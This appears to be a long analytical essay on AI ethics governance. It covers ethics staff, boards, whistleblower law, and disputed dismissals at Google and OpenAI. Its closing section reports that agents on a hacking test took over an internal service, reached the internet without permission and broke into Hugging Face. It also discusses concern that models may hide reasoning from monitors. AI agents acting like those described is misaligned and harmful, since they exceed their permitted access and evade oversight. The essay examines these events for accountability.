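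For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people who worked on "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for ethics work. Their most common complaints were that nobody was accountable, that incentives rewarded the wrong things, and that managers acted only in response to outside pressure. When the researchers presented early results at a machine-learning conference workshop, participants recommended letting people at several levels of a company veto a project.

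*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed of the three studies. It is based on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics staff, though four worked in machine learning without an ethics role. Product teams were mostly friendly to the ethics staff, who nonetheless generally had no authority to require changes, no budget of their own and no formal review early enough to matter.

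These studies don't show how common the problems were. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, but about five in six did not take part, many of them citing non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, but some of those with the worst experiences may have signed agreements that kept them silent. The interviews are useful because they explain how ethics work loses out, even in a company where nobody opposes it.

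### How a fairness problem gets lost

Suppose an ethics employee finds, three weeks before launch, that a transcription tool makes twice as many mistakes with Nigerian speakers as with Californian ones. Nobody disputes her figures, but fixing the problem would take two months, because the company would have to record more speech, pay people to label it and retrain the model.

The product manager controls the time and the money, and has promised a launch date. One former employee told Ali and colleagues in an interview that teams in this position weren't hostile but said, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Ethics staff had better results when a team consulted them at the design stage, but teams often came to them only after training the model, when every change was expensive.

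The company's metrics also favour the launch. Many technology companies judge every team by a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, and promotions depend on it. A two-month delay affects that number immediately, while better transcription for a minority of customers may hardly affect it. Ethics staff therefore try to invent their own metrics. One interviewee said that when he recommended fairness tests, engineers asked which score they had to reach, 80 per cent or 85. Often he could find no answer in the law or the research.

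If the employee gets the tool fixed, she can't show what she achieved, because Nigerian customers receive accurate transcripts and have nothing to complain about. The company knows what the delay cost but can't observe the launch it avoided. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving the platform unchanged would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He said he never saw evidence that concrete while he was there. When a company demands that kind of proof before it acts, the product stays as it is.

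Without a rule to rely on, ethics staff have to persuade teams one at a time. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dave, would find out who had the most influence on a team and make sure that person attended when he presented his results. Another, Kate, said she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Her approach was sensible and seems to have worked, but it makes the ethics work even harder to see, because people at the company will remember the result as an improvement in quality.

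An ethics team's influence also depends on whether individual managers listen to it. A director at one large company bristled when the interviewer asked whether he had ever consulted its fairness team. He said he hadn't needed to, because the company was well managed and fairness issues rarely came up. Academics had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

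Reorganisations then undo some of the persuasion. Technology companies often regroup their staff because they believe small adjustments will make them faster. The intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what his predecessors had already tried. In the transcription tool example, the product manager might promise to fix the problem in the next version and then move to another department, leaving a new manager who had made no such promise.

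The employee can now drop the matter or risk her career by taking it to someone more senior. Dave had started the ethics work at one company, but he left because he expected that he would have to tell a team to cancel a launch and would have no protection if he did. Several interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and had less standing in a mostly male engineering culture. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) describes a similar emotional and moral fatigue among people who do this work, and recommends building ethics into the normal development process so that it does not depend on determined individuals working alone.

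### What has improved since

The early interviews are now partly out of date. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. In the older studies, fairness testing usually happened because one person cared about it or a scandal had broken. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with dedicated jobs, in-house testing procedures and committees that connect the company's principles to its products. Some of these companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which partly solves the problem with metrics. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought AI ethics had become a more important issue.

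The order of priorities hasn't changed much. More than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often put ethics work behind other AI development. That count covers six years and includes brief mentions, so it can't show whether the problem is getting smaller. The studies also provide little evidence about Asia, since only nine included participants there. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research. Readers might expect them to favor the industry, so their finding about priorities is more persuasive.

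Ethics work can increase without improving. Deng and colleagues describe staff who ran every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to argue that the model was fair. A model can pass one metric and fail another, so someone who tries enough of them will probably find one that it passes. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) cites earlier research in which documentation had become merely a compliance task and fairness evaluations were done for show. The paper is mainly about employees with no particular enthusiasm for ethics, and they make most of the decisions that ethics staff are trying to influence.

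### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Several people told Ali and colleagues that Timnit Gebru's case showed how risky it was to object. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several co-authors, including the linguist Emily Bender, wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models. It discussed the models' energy use, the prejudices they learn from training data, and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google was building such models itself, and managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

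Gebru asked who had objected to the paper and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's treatment of women and minorities. In early December, Google told her that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

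Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. An academic conference accepted the paper, and the authors published it in March 2021.

Google dismissed Mitchell that February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. According to news reports, she had used a program to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about racial and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

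Google could be right about the late submission and the documents and still have a serious conflict of interest. It was developing the technology that the paper criticised, and its managers decided whether the paper met the company's standards and whether the authors kept their jobs. In Bovens's terms, there was no forum separate from the people whose conduct was in dispute. After an internal investigation whose findings it did not publish, Google changed how it handles some departures.

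Outsiders know an unusual amount about this case. Gebru and Mitchell had strong academic reputations, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. An employee who asks for two more months to fix a transcription tool can't count on having a similar reputation or similar support.

### Chloé Bakalar and ethics without an owner

Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left at the end of July 2026, less than a year after joining from Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. OpenAI did not announce her departure, according to the Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026), and the Financial Times broke the news on 10 August. She had worked on ethical approaches to building models, how people interact with AI, and whether machines could be conscious. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI did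 not plan to replace her directly, according to Ramesh (2026) in *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure*.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no single person or team owns AI ethics at the company, and that several research teams deal with it as part of building the models, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (2026).

A reasonable argument for that arrangement is that one ethicist can't examine everything a company of thousands produces, and appointing one may encourage everybody else to stop thinking about ethics. Ali and colleagues found product teams that tried to hand all ethics problems to the ethics staff, who didn't know the models well enough to fix them. The argument that safety staff notice problems earlier when they are embedded in research applies to ethics too.

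But sharing responsibility for ethics among several teams brings back the problem of many hands, which is worst for questions that no research team has a reason to ask. A team that makes a model warmer and more talkative will probably measure whether users like it. It may not ask whether lonely people are becoming dependent on the model, unless that is somebody's job. OpenAI's statement doesn't mention any rule requiring teams to ask this question, or anyone who must approve the answer.

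Bakalar has not publicly given a reason for leaving, so her departure isn't evidence of a dispute. Published accounts of her job describe research and advice and don't mention a right to delay a product, so OpenAI may have lost its only specialist without losing a formal check on its launches.

### Is it ethics washing?

Critics accuse companies of ethics washing when they invent or exaggerate a concern for ethics to protect their reputations. They say companies publish principles, give conference talks and appoint a head of ethics to reassure the public and put off regulation. Such motives would explain why a company might hire ethicists but give them so little authority. Deng and colleagues cite studies of finance, recruitment and health care in which organisations formally required fairness testing but rarely provided the expertise to do it.

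Ali and colleagues think the charge is too simple, because the staff they interviewed were sincere and sometimes got products changed. They prefer the term "decoupling", from the study of organisations, for a gap between what an organisation announces and what it does or achieves. A company may publish a rule that its staff ignore. Or the staff may follow the rule, run the fairness test and file the result, then launch the product they would have launched without it.

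The second kind of gap is harder to detect, because the company can produce records showing that everyone complied. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors had made recommendations that the client did not implement. This doesn't prove much alone, since most auditors in any field have probably seen a client ignore some advice. But it does show why we can't conclude that a review mattered just because a company carried it out.

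Decoupling can also happen in good faith. Executives may sincerely believe in their principles and still reward staff only for launches. Their sincerity makes little difference to the person who gets the wrong transcript. Asking whether anybody can stop a launch for an ethical reason, and whether anybody ever has, is more useful than asking whether the company is sincere.

### Microsoft's sign-offs

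Microsoft is a good test of the claim that shared responsibility can work, because it closed an ethics team but kept a system of rules. In March 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that the company had dismissed the last members of its Ethics and Society team as part of 10,000 job cuts. The team had worked with product teams to turn Microsoft's principles into designs. It had about 30 people at its peak in 2020, and a reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven.

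According to Platformer, an executive had told the team that Microsoft's leaders were pushing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. That office, which remained after the cuts, writes the company's rules and reviews difficult cases.

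The main rules are in Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard*, whose second version the company published in June 2022. They would affect the transcription tool in several ways:

1. Before development starts, the team must write an impact assessment, which describes who will use the system and whom it might harm, and reviewers must approve it.
2. The team must say which groups of people the tool may serve badly, set targets for its performance with each of them, and test whether it meets those targets.
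3. If the tool could seriously affect someone's legal position or opportunities in life, injure them or threaten their human rights, the team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI and follow the office's guidance.
4. The team must update the assessment at least once a year and before each new stage of release, and get it approved again.

This addresses many of the interviewees' complaints. An employee who finds the problem with Nigerian speakers can point to a target that the tool has missed, so she doesn't have to rely on personal persuasion. The team faces the question before it trains the model. If a reorganisation moves the product manager, the assessment still exists, and the next manager needs a new approval. The *Standard* also fills a gap in Microsoft's frontier safety framework, which does not list unlawful discrimination among its risks.

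Each part of the company still chooses its own reviewers, who may want the launch as much as the team does. The team also sets its own performance targets, so a manager in a hurry could accept a large difference between groups and pass the test without lying. The Ethics and Society staff used to help with this kind of judgement. One former member told Platformer that people would read the principles and not know how they applied, and that Ethics and Society's job was to show them. Rules work better with someone nearby who can explain them, so Microsoft's claim that it had more people elsewhere only partly answers the objection.

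Microsoft's reviews have a mixed record. In 2022, when it published the *Standard*, Microsoft stopped offering new customers software that guesses people's emotions, age or gender from their faces, and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. The company gave up a product, so the rules had some effect. But The New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. The board was separate from the Office of Responsible AI, but the episode shows that requiring approval doesn't protect people if a team can launch without it.

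Microsoft's example therefore supports shared responsibility only when there are named approvers and written requirements that a team can't bypass. In its statement about Bakalar, OpenAI promised shared responsibility but didn't mention any of these conditions.

### Google's one-week council

Some companies have tried to get independent judgement by setting up an ethics board. Google announced one, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, in March 2019. It had eight members and was to meet four times a year and publish a report on its discussions.

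More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, resigned. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

The limited powers of Google's council were a more basic weakness than its membership, though people usually remember the dispute over who should sit on it. Google did choose the members badly if it wanted employees to trust them. But the council could only give advice, and Google had appointed every member and could abolish the council at will. Even a council that everyone respected could not have held back a product.

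### How to design a board that can bind a company

Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, describe five choices a company has to make:

- Responsibilities: the board might advise the directors, review releases, help to assess risks, check how the company manages them, interpret its principles, or give whistleblowers someone to contact.
- Legal structure: it can be a separate organisation or a group of employees.
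- Members: the company has to decide who appoints them, how long they serve and what would justify removing them.
- Decisions: the board needs voting rules, and its decisions may or may not bind the company.
- Resources: members need enough time, money and information to do the job.

An ethics board's legal structure largely determines whether it can bind the company. An internal board has better access to information and understands how the company works, but it is very unlikely to have legally enforceable powers, because managers or directors can disband it. A company can sign a contract with an external board, agreeing to follow the board's decisions and to pay a penalty if it doesn't. The contract has to specify whether the directors can overrule the board, and by what majority.

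Schuett and colleagues point out that even when the board's decisions are binding, it can't physically make the company obey, and the worst legal consequence is liability for breach of contract. If the penalty for releasing a model without approval is $50 million and the company expects to earn $500 million from releasing it a month early, it might release the model and pay the penalty. To prevent this, the penalty would have to grow with the value of the launch, and few companies would agree to that.

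Smaller details can also leave a board with less power than it appears to have. If blocking a release takes a two-thirds majority, a few members who are close to the company can stop the board from doing it. If only the company can call an emergency meeting, the board may not learn about a dangerous launch until afterwards. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a company should not be able to remove members for their decisions. They also think full-time members would understand the company better, but expect qualified people who are free to do the job to be hard to find.

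A board without binding powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing its objections or resigning. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-armed drones for use in schools, without consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, and Axon paused the project. But a board can resign en masse only once, and the company can then choose new members. Later that year Axon set up a different board to review a limited number of products.

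Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which decides whether particular posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays into a trust, which funds a separate company that employs the board's members under contract. Meta chose the trustees, but it can't cut off a member's pay because it dislikes a ruling. Members serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

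A similar structure for AI launches would be much harder for the company funding it to accept. Restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying an important model could cost a developer hundreds of millions of dollars. The reviewers would also need access to unreleased models and enough technical knowledge to question the people who built them. Meta gave its board the final say over individual posts but left decisions about releasing AI models to its own managers.

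## What happens when an employee objects?

An employee who thinks an AI company is making a dangerous or wrong decision can tell a manager, use an internal reporting channel, write to the directors, go to a regulator, or talk to outsiders such as journalists. Managers usually don't have to respond. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to respond to some anonymous reports and has protected some of the employees who make them. It doesn't protect an employee who takes the same concern to the press or an outside researcher.

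### Telling a manager

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report carried by DT Next, the executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

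The employees got an answer and a reason for it, which is more than a manager owes them. But the executives who judged the warning were also defending the release date, and they had no obligation to tell the board about it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members of Congress complained that OpenAI left the warnings out of its August reply to a letter one of them had sent earlier.

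### Alex Turner's proposal at Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, took his objection to the company's Pentagon deal as far as the chief executive. Early in 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to supply their models for "all lawful use". Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he feared this would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. DeepMind had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Google's AI principles of that year also ruled out weapons, but Google removed that prohibition in February 2025.

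Senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google wouldn't sign such a deal. He didn't believe them, and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and a way to enforce it. Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), describes the proposal's main feature, a review body that would advise on contracts. Google's chief scientist would choose the members, and two of the seven seats would go to Google Cloud, which sells the services. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Managers could overrule it, but the company would have to report any such decisions to its AI staff once a year. To dissolve it, managers would have to give notice and disclose any unresolved breaches it had found.

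Turner spent a week trying to get the proposal to senior people through his managers. On 1 April he sent it directly to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They didn't reply until he sent a reminder, when one of them referred him to more junior colleagues. Those colleagues liked the proposal but said he wouldn't hear back for months. Turner then asked the senior staff to decide at least whether Hassabis should look at it again, and offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They didn't reply. In late April the press reported that Google had signed the deal. Turner found out from a Signal group, and says Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June.

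This is Turner's account, and his essay includes no reply from Google about the proposal. Hassabis has defended the company's general position, arguing that Google needs to work with democratic governments and that its principles haven't changed. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract, apparently because of an ethics review, so its internal checks can sometimes stop military work.

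By Bovens's test, Turner's objection never reached a working forum. Google signed the contract, but an outsider can't tell who rejected the proposal, or whether anyone did. Hassabis could have acted as the forum, since he had asked for the evaluation and could have asked his staff where it was. But nobody had a duty to explain anything to Turner, and he doesn't describe anyone above the policy staff questioning them, or any consequences for them. No company can give a full hearing to every employee who dislikes a customer, but here the chief executive had asked for an evaluation, and on Turner's account his staff let the matter lapse while there was still time to use it.

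Turner had expected formal channels to fail, so he also looked for someone Google couldn't risk losing. He judged that the company could ignore a hundred departing engineers but not Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who had signed the 2018 pledge. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to act. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon, but Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to leave Google. Dean left that summer, though no public information links his departure to the contract. Turner concludes that society can't rely on principled individuals to stand firm, and needs binding contracts and review bodies that managers can't quietly dissolve.

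### Using an internal channel

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to protect staff from retaliation if they use its anonymous reporting channel, to investigate the breaches they report and to correct any it confirms. The board hears regularly about substantial cases. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of a company, to stop staff from raising safety concerns.

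The channel is much more useful to someone who discovers that a team skipped a required test than to someone who thinks the policy itself is too weak. When Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause in February 2026, an employee who thought this was dangerous had no breach to report, because the company had changed the rule instead of breaking it. OpenAI published its own Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, and its *Preparedness Framework* tells staff to use that policy to report violations of the framework.

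California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, made some of this compulsory. A large developer must give certain employees a way to report anonymously that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's safety rules. It must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and any action it takes. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

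The channel employees use to object can matter as much as what they say. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives were not entitled to any particular response. If their warning had met the law's conditions and they had sent it through the anonymous channel, OpenAI would have had to update them monthly, and its directors would have learned of the warning within about three months.

### Going to the board

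Directors don't normally owe an employee an answer, and writing to them can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner said in a June 2024 podcast interview that, while on OpenAI's Superalignment team, he had written a memo arguing that the company did too little to stop foreign governments stealing its secrets. He said he shared it with some directors after a serious security incident, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

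OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and his colleague Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was a major reason for dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* acknowledges that the detailed account comes only from Aschenbrenner.

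If he is right, OpenAI treated telling its own directors about a risk as misconduct, only months after a board had dismissed the chief executive partly because it felt uninformed. The quarterly reports to directors that California requires should help, because employees no longer have to approach a director themselves. But the company's staff still handle the reports and decide how to describe the problem.

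### Why ordinary whistleblower law often fails

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. California's general statute protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that their employer has broken a law or regulation. US federal protection depends on the industry or the kind of offence, with separate rules for areas such as nuclear power, aviation and securities fraud.

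Many of the risks that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. A company might train a model that it can't reliably control, or release one after a week of testing when its own staff wanted two months. An employee who objects to such a decision may have no violation to report to a regulator. This was especially clear in Turner's case, because the contract he opposed allowed only lawful uses.

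Senate Bill 53 partly closes this gap. An employee can report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no other law. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage in one incident, for instance because a model helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses much the same threshold. Large developers must also follow their own published safety frameworks, so an employee can report a breach of the framework as a breach of the law. But the company writes the framework, and if it removes a promise, employees can no longer report a breach of it.

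The law protects reports to California's attorney general, to a federal authority, to someone with authority over the employee, or to certain colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish an employee for such a report or forbid it by contract. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

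These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor who labels training data is not covered, and an engineer on a product team may not be either. The employee in the last section who found that a transcription tool worked badly for Nigerian speakers could not use this law, because unfair errors are not a catastrophic risk. The attorney general does not have to reply to an employee who reports a risk. The law's other duties fall mostly on the company.

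In the European Union, employees can report concerns to the AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models. In November 2025 the office opened an online tool that accepts reports in any official EU language and lets people exchange messages with the office anonymously. When the tool opened, the Commission said that from 2 August 2026 the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive would also protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and gives authorities three months to respond, or six in justified cases. It still requires a breach of EU law, but the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious risk may be a breach. It is much less clear whether the directive would protect an engineer dismissed in San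 Francisco.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend whistleblower protections in the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and members of the House introduced a matching bill. It would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure is legal. Someone who lost their job for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and no employment contract could waive these rights. Both chambers sent the bill to committee, and it has not become law.

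### OpenAI's leaving agreements

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the agreement secret. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for many was worth more than everything else they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign. He said the equity he expected to give up was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

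Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the clause allowing this and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power. Altman may have signed them without reading them closely, but employees had good reason to take the threat to their equity seriously. Within days, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity and released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the promise was mutual.

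The threat could deter former employees even if OpenAI never carried it out. Anyone deciding whether to speak to a journalist had to weigh an uncertain public benefit against possibly losing millions of dollars, and the secrecy clause made it harder to find out what others had done. In July 2024 a group of senators sent OpenAI a letter that lists the company's employment practices among the things the public must be able to trust (Office of Senator Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024).

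### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. They argued that AI companies have important information about risks but only weak obligations to share it with governments, and none to share it with the public. They asked the companies for four commitments:

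1. Don't use agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't take away earned financial benefits as punishment for it.
2. Set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Don't retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

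OpenAI has largely met the first request by releasing its former employees, and Anthropic's policy makes a similar promise. California's law partly meets the second, but its anonymous channel leads to the company's own officers and directors, not to an independent organisation. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept because it means tolerating someone breaking a confidentiality agreement. The letter's signatories limited this request by agreeing that staff should try a good anonymous process, once one exists, before going public. Even then, the company and an employee who lost an internal argument may disagree about whether the process worked.

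### The three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation.

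The three had been arguing about models' reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to see why a model misbehaved. OpenAI's staff did this to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni and Korbak feared that new designs would let models reason while writing down fewer of the steps. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni wrote a similar one and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he shared a version with company secrets removed.

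On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more capable but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the three researchers' Signal chats with him. The security team had them unlock their personal phones and found that some had set messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential information.

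The table lists the reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them. It draws on the Journal's investigation, Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), reporting by The Indian Express, and Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

| Researcher | Work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|---|
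| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The same investigation, and an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable | He talked too much to outside safety groups; disappearing messages | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
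| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Repeated access to an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to end the access, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation. In an open letter on 8 October, they wrote that they had dealt with outsiders in coordination with directors and top executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to limit its work with outside assessors.

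OpenAI replied the next day in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising concerns and cited a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter". It did not specify that breach, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. The newsletter writer Zvi noted in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI did not claim to have told the three what the further breach was.

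Some evidence supports OpenAI. The company had tolerated a lot of public criticism from the same people. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes Korbak as writing on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Other staff openly discussed the risk of extinction. OpenAI may also have evidence that it can't publish without revealing the secrets it was trying to protect.

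The reasons the researchers heard are hard to reconcile, and the company rejected part of one when it said that Wang's access was not the problem. Korbak heard his reason from OpenAI's head of safety, the executive to whom safety staff would ordinarily bring a concern. The researchers addressed their letter to directors, the Safety and Security Committee and other oversight groups, but OpenAI's research leaders gave the public reply, so managers were publicly judging their own decision. The committee would be a better forum because it could examine the investigators' evidence in private and report whether that evidence supported the dismissals.

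Outsiders can't yet tell whether the dismissals were justified. The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motives than on whether they know what the three were fired for. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise concerns. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be reasonable, because staff who don't know which conversation got someone fired will avoid permitted conversations too.

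Constantin reports that on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They requested answers by 13 November, but a letter from individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply.

California's law may protect the concerns the three raised inside OpenAI, but it doesn't protect their messages to Greenblatt, who was neither a public official nor an OpenAI manager. If they could show that their internal warnings met the law's test of danger and contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, and to produce the reasons it has so far kept private.

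### How much secrecy is justified?

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival could copy a design that took years and billions of dollars to develop, and an attacker could use details of a model's safeguards to get round them. A leak can also spread a dangerous idea. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called The Information's article confused but worried publicly about starting a race to build models that nobody can monitor. If managers expect leaks, they may share less with their own safety staff, who would then miss problems they could have fixed.

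The case for disclosure is that the people at risk are mostly outside the company and can't learn about the danger otherwise. Many warnings also reveal no trade secrets. The two employees who said OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly could have told a regulator that without helping a competitor build anything.

The three researchers' concern was harder to share because it was about the model's design. An outsider can't properly judge whether a new model hides its reasoning without knowing something about how it works. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives METR's staff access much like an employee's, but the Journal reports that it excludes categories of information such as model architectures because of the risk of leaks. This exclusion keeps METR from examining the kind of change that worried Balesni and Korbak.

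A better compromise would let employees give the full details to experts who must keep them secret. A regulator can promise confidentiality, but few regulators employ people who could evaluate a new model design. The independent organisation that the "Right to Warn" letter calls for could employ such people, if companies agreed to let staff speak to it.

The European directive protects an employee who goes public after reporting a breach to the authorities and seeing no appropriate action within the deadline. This rule is useful because a deadline is easier to apply than a judgement that the process has failed. Three months may be too long to wait if a model is due out next week, but the directive also allows immediate disclosure if the person has reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is imminent. A report that meets the directive's conditions can be lawful even if it includes trade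 secrets.

Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for everyday contact between staff and outside auditors. OpenAI could specify which messaging apps staff may use, which subjects are off limits and who can authorise an exception. That would protect its secrets at least as well as dismissing people for a breach it won't describe, and staff would know what they could say.

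## Who answered for the incidents of 2026?

California has sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. No OpenAI executive or manager is known to have lost a job, pay or authority because of the attack. OpenAI has publicly described in detail how the agents broke in, but it has said much less about which people could have stopped them and why they didn't.

### From the first signs to the lawsuit

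The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the models' full abilities. Many agents couldn't solve their tasks and began looking for answers outside the test. Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report and from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- Late May: an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet when they weren't allowed to.
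- 27 June: a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- 5 July: after an internal service failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service and closed the route the agents had used.
- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
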